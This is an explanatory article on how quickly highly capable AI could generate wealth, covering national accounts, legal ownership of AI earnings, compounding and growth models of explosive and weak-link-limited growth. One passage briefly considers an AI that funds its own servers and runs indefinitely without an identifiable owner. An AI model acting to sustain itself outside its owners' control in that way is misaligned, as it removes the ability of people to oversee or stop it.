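# How quickly a highly capable AI could generate wealth

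## How AI work becomes income and how income compounds

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do paid work such as writing software, drafting documents and answering customers' questions. The more capable ones work as agents, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. How quickly such a system could make anyone rich depends on what it sells, what it costs to run, how much buyers want of it and what its owner does with the proceeds. Economists ask this question about both a single business, which might begin with an agent and a thousand dollars, and the whole economy, whose yearly output they measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Growth is calculated the same way for both, but a rate that a small firm can sustain for a year or two may be impossible for a country.

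### Revenue, value added, profit and wealth

Discussions of AI and money often confuse four quantities, including revenue, value added and profit. Revenue is what a firm takes in from sales. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, explains value added and profit with the example of a kayak maker. The firm buys fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy, and employs one person to deliver the boats. Its value added is its sales minus the cost of the materials and energy. Out of that it pays the employee and its taxes, and the remainder is profit.

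Suppose an AI business sells $100,000 worth of market reports and pays $70,000 of that to the company whose model writes them. Its value added is $30,000. The other $70,000 is revenue for the model company, which buys electricity and rents data centres. Adding up everyone's revenue would count the same dollars several times, so GDP is instead the sum of value added across all industries, which counts them once. *Measuring GDP*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, gives two other ways to reach the same total: adding up what final users spend, or adding up the incomes that production generates. The income method matters here because it means that whatever AI adds to a country's output must appear as pay, profit or tax receipts. The primer also distinguishes nominal GDP, measured in current prices, from real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Growth rates for whole economies below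 are for real GDP.

Young companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. National accountants annualise figures the same way, multiplying a monthly figure by 12 and a quarterly one by 4 (BEA, *Glossary*, 2019). The result is a rate, so a firm with annualised revenue of $12 million may have collected only $1 million so far.

Wealth is the value of what someone owns, minus debts, on a given day, so it is a stock, while the other three are flows. It can rise without any production. If investors decide that an AI company is worth twice what they thought last month, its shareholders' stakes double in value, even though the company has sold nothing extra. BEA excludes such capital gains from income in the national accounts, but notes that people can borrow against them or save less because of them. A founder's wealth can therefore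 grow far faster than the company's output, so either one is poor evidence of the other.

### Who owns what an AI earns

The BEA glossary defines an asset as a store of value over which "ownership rights are enforced". An AI ordinarily has no such rights. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons able to own or transfer anything. Idaho and Utah have enacted laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. A Tennessee act of April 2026 excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Under a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, an AI could not hold title to land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets, and any such property would belong to the person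 or organisation responsible for the AI.

The money therefore goes to people and firms, usually the operator, who sets the agent to work and keeps the profit, and the model's developer, who collects a fee for its use. An AI cannot avoid this by founding a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that the "Parent" that created an "Orphan" AI would require the Orphan to return its profits, perhaps through an instruction in the Orphan's original code. Under existing rules, the Orphan could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it.

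Delaware, where many large American companies register, may become a partial exception to the last point. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay heads the firm leading the work with industry and Patibanda-Sanchez is the state's Secretary of State. The company could hold property and take on debts at the agent's direction, but its one member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it funded. The scheme would be a supervised 30-month test that excludes banking. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that in mid-November 2026 it was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

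When people say an AI earned a million dollars, they ordinarily mean that its owner or operator earned it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a harder case, an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and so runs indefinitely, possibly with no identifiable owner. Such a system would control money without legally owning it. The paper suggests that courts might treat it as maritime law treats a ship, which the authorities can arrest and sue in its own right.

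### Routes to income

An owner has five main ways to turn an AI's abilities into money, and each runs into a limit of its own.

- Selling labour by the task. A customer pays for a finished translation, a repaired program or a set of accounts. Growth stops when the AI runs out of customers with such tasks to hand over, and well before then the extra supply tends to push the price down.
- Selling digital products, such as an app, a game or a data service. The AI makes the thing once and the owner sells it many times. What limits sales is the number of people who want it, come across it and don't choose a rival's near-copy.
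- Trading in financial markets. The profit comes from buying what the market has priced too low or selling what it has priced too high. Each order moves the price towards where it ought to be, so the trade uses up the opportunity that made it pay. A strategy that does well with $100,000 may earn nothing on $1 billion.
- Inventing and licensing. An AI finds a new material or a better chip design, and the owner charges other firms to use it. One good idea can serve an entire industry, so the ceiling is high. But laboratory tests, official approval and the licensee's own factories set the pace, and the owner can charge only as long as a patent or secrecy keeps imitators out.
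- Reinvesting in computing power or physical plant. The owner spends the profit on chips that run more copies of the AI, or on a factory or a warehouse. Here the limits are delivery times, building sites and electricity, along with the need to find customers for whatever the new equipment makes.

Trading differs from the other four in its effect on the economy. A gain from a change in price is a capital gain, which BEA excludes from corporate profits because no current production lies behind it, and much of it comes out of the pocket of whoever took the other side. An AI that traded brilliantly could make its owner very rich and add next to nothing to GDP. (Better prices do help to steer investment to the right places, but that is a slower and much smaller effect.)

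### Why digital goods scale quickly

Nearly all the cost of software is in making the first copy. The marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, is close to zero because another copy is only another download. A chair maker, by contrast, needs roughly twice the wood and twice the hours to sell twice as many chairs. If a program costs $1 million to write and one cent per copy to deliver, a thousand buyers must each pay about $1,000 to cover the cost, while a million buyers need to pay only $1.01 each. A software firm can therefore grow as fast as it finds customers. Its rivals can too, and when several of them sell similar products, competition pushes the price down towards the marginal cost and customers get most of the benefit.

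AI models have the same cost structure, but each copy can also do skilled work. Training is the first-copy cost, which *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) put in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading systems of the time. The developer can then run the trained model on as many machines as it can get. Each new copy has all the original's skills from the moment it starts, without the years of schooling that every new surgeon needs.

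But each running copy occupies a computer for as long as it works, so it isn't free like a download. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) roughly estimates that each AI worker would need $15,000 of hardware. This assumes that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, and that a dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 a year. It also assumes that AI software uses its operations as efficiently as a brain does, which nobody knows to be true, and hardware prices have changed since. If the estimate is right, an AI worker is cheap compared with a salary, but a million of them would still need $15 billion of equipment. An AI that sells its labour has to pay for computing on every job, whereas one that sells finished software can multiply its sales at almost no extra cost.

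### Doubling times

Money compounds when the owner reinvests the earnings, so that each month's return comes from a larger sum. For example, $1,000 earning 10% a month grows to nearly $1 million in six years if the owner reinvests everything. If the owner instead spends the $100 earned each month, they collect $7,200 over the same period and still have the original $1,000.

The doubling time of a quantity growing at a constant rate is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, or 7 months at 10% a month. The exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + r) with r the growth rate as a fraction, gives 7.3 months. Ten doublings multiply a sum by 1,024, so at this rate $1,000 would grow to $1 million in about six years and $1 billion in another six. After about 22 years the account would hold more than $70 trillion, the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the entire capital stock of the United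 States, so growth must slow long before then.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4.7% a year | 15 years | 2 | 4 |
| 16.6% a year | 4.5 years | 10 | 100 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,600 |
| 10% a month (214% a year) | 7.3 months | 28 million | 800 trillion |

The second and third rows come from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). The two economists think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which most people would call a spectacular success, takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average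 6.1% over the remaining ten for the country to become twice as rich, and nearly 25% for it to become ten times as rich.

A one-time rise in the level of productivity speeds up growth only while it spreads. If AI makes an economy 20% more productive over ten years and nothing further happens, growth runs about 1.8 percentage points faster for that decade and then returns to its earlier rate, though the country stays richer. A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a process whose gains keep producing further gains, as the reinvested $1,000 did.

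Researchers call the most extreme case explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more. Tom Davidson chose that number in a 2021 analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy because it is ten times the roughly 3% annual growth seen since 1900. World output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. At ten times the usual speed, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition by requiring output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%. Otherwise, a world that lost 40% of its output in a disaster and grew by 50% the next year would count as growing explosively, despite still being poorer than before the disaster. The research group Epoch AI also uses growth above 30% as its strict threshold.

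### Small sums, large sums and whole economies

An AI agent that makes 10% a month on $1,000 won't necessarily make 10% on $10,000. Suppose the agent earns $100 a month by buying underpriced second-hand cameras and reselling them. Its owner adds another $9,000, but the supply of underpriced cameras is limited, and the monthly profit rises only to $300. The return on the whole sum has dropped to 3%, and the return on the added money is about 2%. How fast a business can compound depends on the return on added money, which small trials rarely reveal. An owner can move on to new products and bigger markets, as successful companies do, but each step then depends on finding the next opportunity, and a 10% return in the first month is weak evidence that this will happen.

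A company can still grow very fast for a while, because it starts small and can take customers from others. In a market with sales of $10 billion a year, an AI firm might increase its sales a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, while its competitors lose $990 million in sales and the market stays the same size. The economy gains only to the extent that the firm does the job with fewer people and materials, and the people and materials no longer needed produce something else. An industry that makes up 2% of GDP and doubles its value added within a year, without taking anything from other industries, adds two percentage points to that year's growth. For the whole economy to grow by 30%, either nearly every industry must grow very fast or a few must become so large that they make up most of the economy.

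A single firm that wants more chips, power or land can outbid other buyers for what already exists, but the world economy as a whole has to produce more. Some inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can increase them by reinvesting output. Korinek puts computing power and robots in that group. He expects land, raw materials and perhaps energy to stay scarce and become more expensive as computers and robots multiply.

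## Growth models in which machines replace labour and reproduce

A country that wants more machines can invest more and build them, but it can't do the same with workers. Economists usually study the consequences with a growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Its core is one equation for a whole economy's yearly output:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, or GDP. K is the value of the capital stock, which includes machines, buildings and computers, and L is the number of workers. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that more capital and labour do not account for. Economists use it as a measure of technology and efficiency. The exponent a sets how strongly output responds to extra capital and is about 0.3 in rich countries.

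### Why adding machines stops helping

If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same workers and technology, output rises by only about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the example of handing out laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

The rest of the model keeps track of the capital stock. Each year people save a fraction s of output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out, which is depreciation. Capital therefore grows at this rate:

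growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

A rich country might plausibly save 25% of its output, lose 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, and produce yearly output equal to one third of its capital stock. Its capital then grows by 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. Once capital has doubled, with the same workers, each dollar of it produces 21 cents a year instead of 33, and output grows by only 0.1% a year because nearly all the saving goes on replacing what wears out. Any further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

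### When machines do the labour

Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. A country that doubles its machines also doubles its workforce, so it can run a second copy of every factory and office. Output doubles however large the capital stock already is, and the production equation simplifies to Y = A × K. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes A in this equation as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Output grows at s × A − δ as long as nothing else runs short.

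With the earlier numbers, that rate is still 3.3%. Full automation keeps growth from fading but doesn't make it faster. For growth to reach 30% a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year, more than four times the earlier figure. Saving more would alone fall just short, because even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by only 28% a year.

Computer chips make the target harder to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a data-centre chip works for three years and also test a depreciation rate of 30% a year. At that rate, an economy made entirely of chips would need $1.20 of output per dollar of capital just to maintain its capital stock.

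| Saving rate | Depreciation | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $0.33 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 5% | $0.33 | 28% |
| 25% | 5% | $1.40 | 30% |
| 25% | 30% | $0.33 | −22% |
| 25% | 30% | $1.20 | 0% |
| 25% | 30% | $2.40 | 30% |

A real automated economy would use both chips and longer-lived equipment. If chips made up 70% of its capital, it would have to produce about $2.10 a year per dollar of capital to sustain 30% growth. The speed of growth therefore depends mostly on how quickly a machine produces enough to cover the cost of its replacement. That takes three years at 33 cents a year per dollar of capital, and less than six months at $2.10.

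### Why automated capital might be that productive

Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives three drivers of explosive growth. One is that a machine that replaces a worker produces what the worker did and might cost much less. They put their $15,000 AI worker into a Solow-style model fitted to the US economy of 2019 and hold technology fixed. Investors in the model split their money to make growth as fast as possible, with 70% going to AI workers and 30% to other capital. Each dollar of capital then produces about $1.50 a year. With saving of 20% and no depreciation, the economy grows by 30% a year.

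Ignoring depreciation matters a lot. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and other capital loses 5%, the same model with 25% saving gives growth of about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that saving of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would be enough for explosive growth even if all capital wore out at 30% a year. A single halving of hardware prices, which they expect about every two and a half years, would also be enough, raising growth from 15% to nearly 40%. But the estimate could just as easily be too high, since matching a brain might take ten times as much computing as they assume. Output would then fall back to about 30 cents per dollar of capital, and they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices. The $15,000 also leaves out the robot's body, and adding a $100,000 industrial robot for every AI worker would have nearly the same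 effect.

In that calculation growth is fast but steady. Growth keeps accelerating only if doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Davidson argues that automation would bring this about, because any number of factories can use the same solar-panel design at once. Twice as many machines and machine workers can produce twice as much with existing ideas. If the economy also doubles its research, all those factories can use the better ideas that result, and output more than doubles.

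Davidson thinks a similar feedback loop sped up growth for most of history. More output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Yearly growth of world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth levelled off. Robots that can do any job would restore the loop, since output could buy labour again.

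The evidence for this reading of history is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that those with more people in 10,000 BCE had better technology in 1500, which fits the theory. But a model that David Roodman built on the same mechanism did not predict how sharply growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, which suggests a separate, one-time change. Nobody has good data on output in ancient times, so the question may stay open.

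New ideas also get harder to find. Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that in the United States a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this and find that growth still accelerates if a 1% rise in machines and machine workers adds more than 0.68% to output. If copying every factory doubles output, that 1% rise adds 1%, well above the threshold.

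Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver of explosive growth is a one-time jump in output while automation spreads. If machines took over 90% of tasks and could do almost unlimited amounts of them, people could move into the other 10%, and in one version of the model output rises a hundredfold. At 30% a year that rise takes about 18 years, so a faster transition would count as explosive even if growth then stopped. They trust this argument less than the other two. It depends on how much the unautomated tasks limit total output, and on having far more chips than the world now owns.

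In a survey revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek cover a wider range of models and find that growth rises dramatically in nearly all of them once machines can build machines, whether or not AI also automates research. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, to rise above one. They put it at one or less today, so a shortage of workers still limits output. They also add a fixed supply of land and other natural resources. If owners of these resources collect 5% of all income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would bring growth of 20%. In an economy that also has a fixed workforce, growth is only 1.5 times the rate of progress. In most of these models, the workers' share of income falls towards zero and the gains go to the machines' owners.

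### How long machines would take to copy themselves

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robots build factories that build more and better robots. They call the paper a rough research note, and estimate the loop's initial speed in two ways, one of which starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, a $100,000 robot that returns 200% a year. Davidson and Hadshar then add the cost of building new robot factories, and of building them in a hurry, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Cheaper labour in robot-making shortens it to about one year.

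A robot earns a human wage only while robots are scarce, and the price of its work falls as they multiply. The five-month figure starts from wages, so it is a better guide to a single business than to an economy. A firm that rents out the first few thousand robots can charge nearly what a person would cost. It can also buy robots and floor space from existing suppliers, while an economy has to build the manufacturers as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects such returns to attract outside investors until the market saturates, so the firm needn't wait for its own profits and could grow as fast as manufacturers can deliver.

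Davidson and Hadshar's other method does not use wages. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or 48 cents per dollar of capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because robots can work at night and AI might run the factories better. The calculation assumes that owners reinvest every dollar and that nothing wears out. If owners reinvested 25% of the 48 cents and capital depreciated by 5% a year, the stock would grow by 7% a year.

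The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and adds data on the equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if robots did all the work, owners reinvested everything and technology otherwise stood still. He finds that it could double every 1.2 years with factories running their current hours. Less detailed data for other rich countries give similar results, with Germany slowest at 1.8 years.

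His robots cost $30,000 each, assuming mass production, and would earn that back in six weeks at a human wage of $30 an hour. The economy still takes more than a year to double because robots and data centres make up only about 2% of its output. Most of the rest is construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry, which has to double too. Making labour free would shorten the doubling time only to 1.1 years, and making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen it to 2.1 years.

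| What reproduces | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year | 5 months, or about 1 year with new factories |
| US factories | All value added reinvested, no wear | 2 years, or about 1 year with night work and better management |
| A whole automated economy | Current hours, all output reinvested, no delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, running round the clock | Costlier mining and energy, 6-month delay for buildings | 1.2 years |
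| The same, with people consuming part of the output | Saving as in a standard economic model | 2.2 years |
| Round the clock, all power from nuclear plants | All output reinvested, no delays | 1.4 years |
| Round the clock, all power from solar panels and batteries | All output reinvested, no delays | 1.5 years |

The most doubtful assumption is how much output people would reinvest. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. After replacing worn-out capital, people can consume or reinvest the remaining output, and growth in Binder's model is roughly proportional to the share they reinvest. If they reinvested a quarter, the round-the-clock figures would give growth of about 16% a year, well short of explosive. Binder expects them to reinvest much more, since a country or company that didn't would soon fall behind its rivals.

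These are also speeds for an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry and robots. A second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to such an economy, starting with a small automated sector that reinvests everything and also receives a share of GDP each year. If that sector would double every 1.2 years on its own, and capital is worth three times yearly output, total output first doubles after about nine years with a 1% share, and after about five years with a 10% share. Electricity generation grows slowly because power stations need so much capital. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects it to double in four years and again in the next two. The solar estimate may be too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called that far too little for a reliable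 supply.

Better technology would speed up this growth. Factories without people need no driver's cabs, management offices or payroll systems, as a third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out. Davidson and Hadshar judge from other industries that the cost of robots would halve after every one to five doublings in their number. If each halving took three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take eighteen months in total and the three after that nine months. They suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall to a limit of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in six weeks. This is weak evidence about machines, since nobody has built one that reproduces the way these animals do.

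### Regulation, resources and the pace of automation

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow even if AI could do nearly all human work. They give five of them a 10% to 33% chance of preventing it, and the other four a 1% to 10% chance. If the nine were independent, the chance that at least one applied would be between 43% and 91%. They aren't independent, since a very capable AI would help overcome several at once. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at roughly even if such AI arrives, and Davidson puts it at more than one in three.

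Governments could restrict the training of large models, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the country that dropped them first would gain so much. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving, and failed because people smuggled them out. But a power station can't be built without the planning authorities noticing, and permits for physical construction may matter more to growth than rules about software. Binder argues, in an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, that output could double about every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition makes restraint unstable. This argument seems more persuasive about whether the growth happens somewhere than about when it starts.

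Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land almost a hundredfold. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little harm, because mining is only about 1% of US output, but he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. These figures show how far growth could go, but not how fast. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu have for rapid growth is China, which sustained about 10% a year and once reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, or about 30%, every year, without richer countries to copy from. Davidson puts the chance of a bottleneck preventing 30% growth at under one half, but says he spent very little time on the question.

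Automation might also happen too slowly for growth to reach the 30% threshold. Even a ten-thousandfold rise in output means growth of only 12% a year if it is spread over 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, and a ten-thousandfold rise over 35 years, the middle of that range, averages almost exactly 30% a year. They expect growth to be concentrated near the end, when machines take over the last tasks that were holding back the rest. Trammell and Korinek updated earlier tests to 2025, also examined the supply chains for robots and computers, and found little evidence that machines had begun to drive growth in this way.

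### Is the method sound?

Samuel Hammond's main objection to these models, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that Y = A × K gives steady growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually dies away, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. He is right about the very long run, but small changes in the exponent matter less in the first few decades. An economy growing at 30% whose exponent is lowered to 0.95 still grows at 26% when capital has multiplied tenfold, and at 23% when it has multiplied a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.7, those rates are 13% and 4%. A natural-resource share of 5% suggests an exponent near 0.95, unless that share rises as resources run short.

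Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and good ideas about pizza don't necessarily help make hamburgers. This objection is stronger against accelerating growth than against steady growth, which needs no new ideas.

His question about who would buy all the output is harder to answer. If owners spend their whole income on more machines, he argues, production outruns consumption and profits collapse. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would absorb about nine years of growth at 30% a year, provided those people have the income to pay for it. Consumption could also lag behind production if, as in an economy Trammell and Korinek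 describe, machines build machines unaided but consumer goods still require people. If the exponent on capital in consumer industries is 0.3, a capital stock growing at 30% a year raises consumption by only 9% a year.

Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects the prices of manufactured goods to collapse. The revenue of the machines' owners depends on price as much as quantity. If a robot factory doubles its output every year while the price of a robot halves, its revenue stays the same.

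## Growth models in which unautomated tasks hold back output

If machines could do all human work, an economy could keep copying itself. Until then, the tasks that people still do can hold back total output. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, gives the example of an iPhone in a 2026 talk titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell the phone and look after the customers, and a failure at any of these steps can greatly reduce the value of the whole. Economists call an essential task that limits output in this way a weak link. In an essay with the same title (2026), Jones accepts that AI may well speed up growth but argues that the large gains will have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For instance, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion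 almost instantly.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If this elasticity is below one, output stays finite even when one task becomes unlimited. A separate elasticity measures how easily a machine can replace a person at the same task. For example, a robot might perfectly replace a bus driver, even though more bus driving can't make up for a shortage of nurses. The fast growth in Trammell and Korinek's models requires machines to replace people easily. This is compatible with a low elasticity between tasks, because once machines can do every task, none has to stay scarce.

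### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen to GDP if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and everything else stayed as it was. With two groups of tasks, the model is:

Y^((e−1)/e) = a × X^((e−1)/e) + b × Z^((e−1)/e)

Y is total output, X and Z are the amounts of the two groups of tasks, a and b set how much each group matters, and e is the elasticity between them. In a competitive market, each group's share of total income is its term on the right divided by the term on the left. Let s be the share of Z, the group that AI takes over. When e is below one the exponent is negative, so the Z term shrinks to zero as Z grows towards infinity. That leaves only the X term, which was a fraction 1 − s of the original total. Solving for output gives:

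new output = old output × (1 − s)^(e/(e−1))

If e is one half, the exponent is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). The tasks then add up like the stages of a journey. If the flight takes five hours of a ten-hour trip and becomes instantaneous, the trip still takes five hours, so the traveller can make twice as many trips.

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Doing the same for half of all tasks would double output, and for 90% of tasks it would multiply output by ten. The results vary a great deal with the elasticity:

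| Share of income going to the automated tasks | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough figure for all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all of those jobs would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports a similar calculation. In it, AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which fits an elasticity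 of 0.2.

These are one-time gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take to arrive. A doubling over ten years is growth of 7.2% a year, more than three times the usual American rate. A tenfold rise over ten years is 26% a year, which is close to explosive. Over 30 years, the same gains are 2.3% and 8% a year. Even if unautomated tasks hold back output, growth could therefore be very fast for a decade if AI takes over enough tasks quickly enough.

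The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that people whose tasks are automated do nothing afterwards. Suppose they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them. At an elasticity of one half, output would then rise fourfold when AI took over half the tasks, and a hundredfold at 90%. But programmers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, so the formula's smaller figures are probably the better guide to the first few years.

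### Where the money goes

In the same model, owners of AI can earn less as it becomes more productive. Suppose an economy produces $100, half of which pays for tasks done by AI, and AI then becomes ten times as productive at those tasks. With an elasticity of one half, output rises to $182. But the price of the AI's tasks falls so far that their sellers collect only about $17, down from $50. The other $165 goes to whoever does the remaining tasks. If the AI's productivity kept rising without limit, its owners' share of income would fall towards zero, unless they faced so little competition that they could keep prices up.

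Something like this has happened with computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, and computers are now widespread. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to owners of information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to about 3.0%.

A small AI business can avoid both problems for a while. It can hire the salespeople or electricians it needs at the going wage, and its sales are too small to move the market price. As AI businesses grow and compete for the same scarce workers, those workers' wages rise and the price of the AI's output falls.

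Over time this process leads to Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did 200 years ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As slowly improving work takes up a growing share of total spending, economic growth falls towards the rate at which that work improves. Suppose half of income goes to tasks that improve by 20% a year and half to tasks that improve by 0.5%, again with an elasticity of one half. The economy grows by about 9% in the first year, 3% after ten years and 1% after twenty.

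Growth fades in this example because the fast-improving tasks are always the same ones. An economy can avoid this slowdown if machines keep taking over new tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much that process contributed to American growth. In their model, a firm replaces workers at a task when a machine becomes the cheaper option. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving quickly while the worker would have improved slowly. This gives them an equation for the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

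TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline covers people's own improvement at their tasks, plus anything unrelated to machines. In the US private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023 and capital received about 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. (The figures already exclude gains from better education.)

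To get these numbers, they needed to know what share of tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least a hundred tasks that a sector has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do, and then asked how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. People now do only 19% of tasks but receive 58% of income, as one would expect if those tasks are weak links.

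Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but never taken on a new task. Capital's share of income, which actually reached 42%, would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have been at least one percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%. Farming would have lost 28% of its TFP growth since 1950. For four other industries, they freeze automation in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The losses are 20% in computers, 50% in both retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

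The 87% depends heavily on the elasticity and on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that TFP would have shrunk with automation frozen. The estimate also relies on ChatGPT's account of how Americans worked in 1957. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the minimum lead of machines over people in annual improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth largely disappears. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link' in our results so far". In that version, machines improved at least 5 points faster than people, and freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. The other figures come from the March version, which is still labeled preliminary.

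### Two simulations of the future

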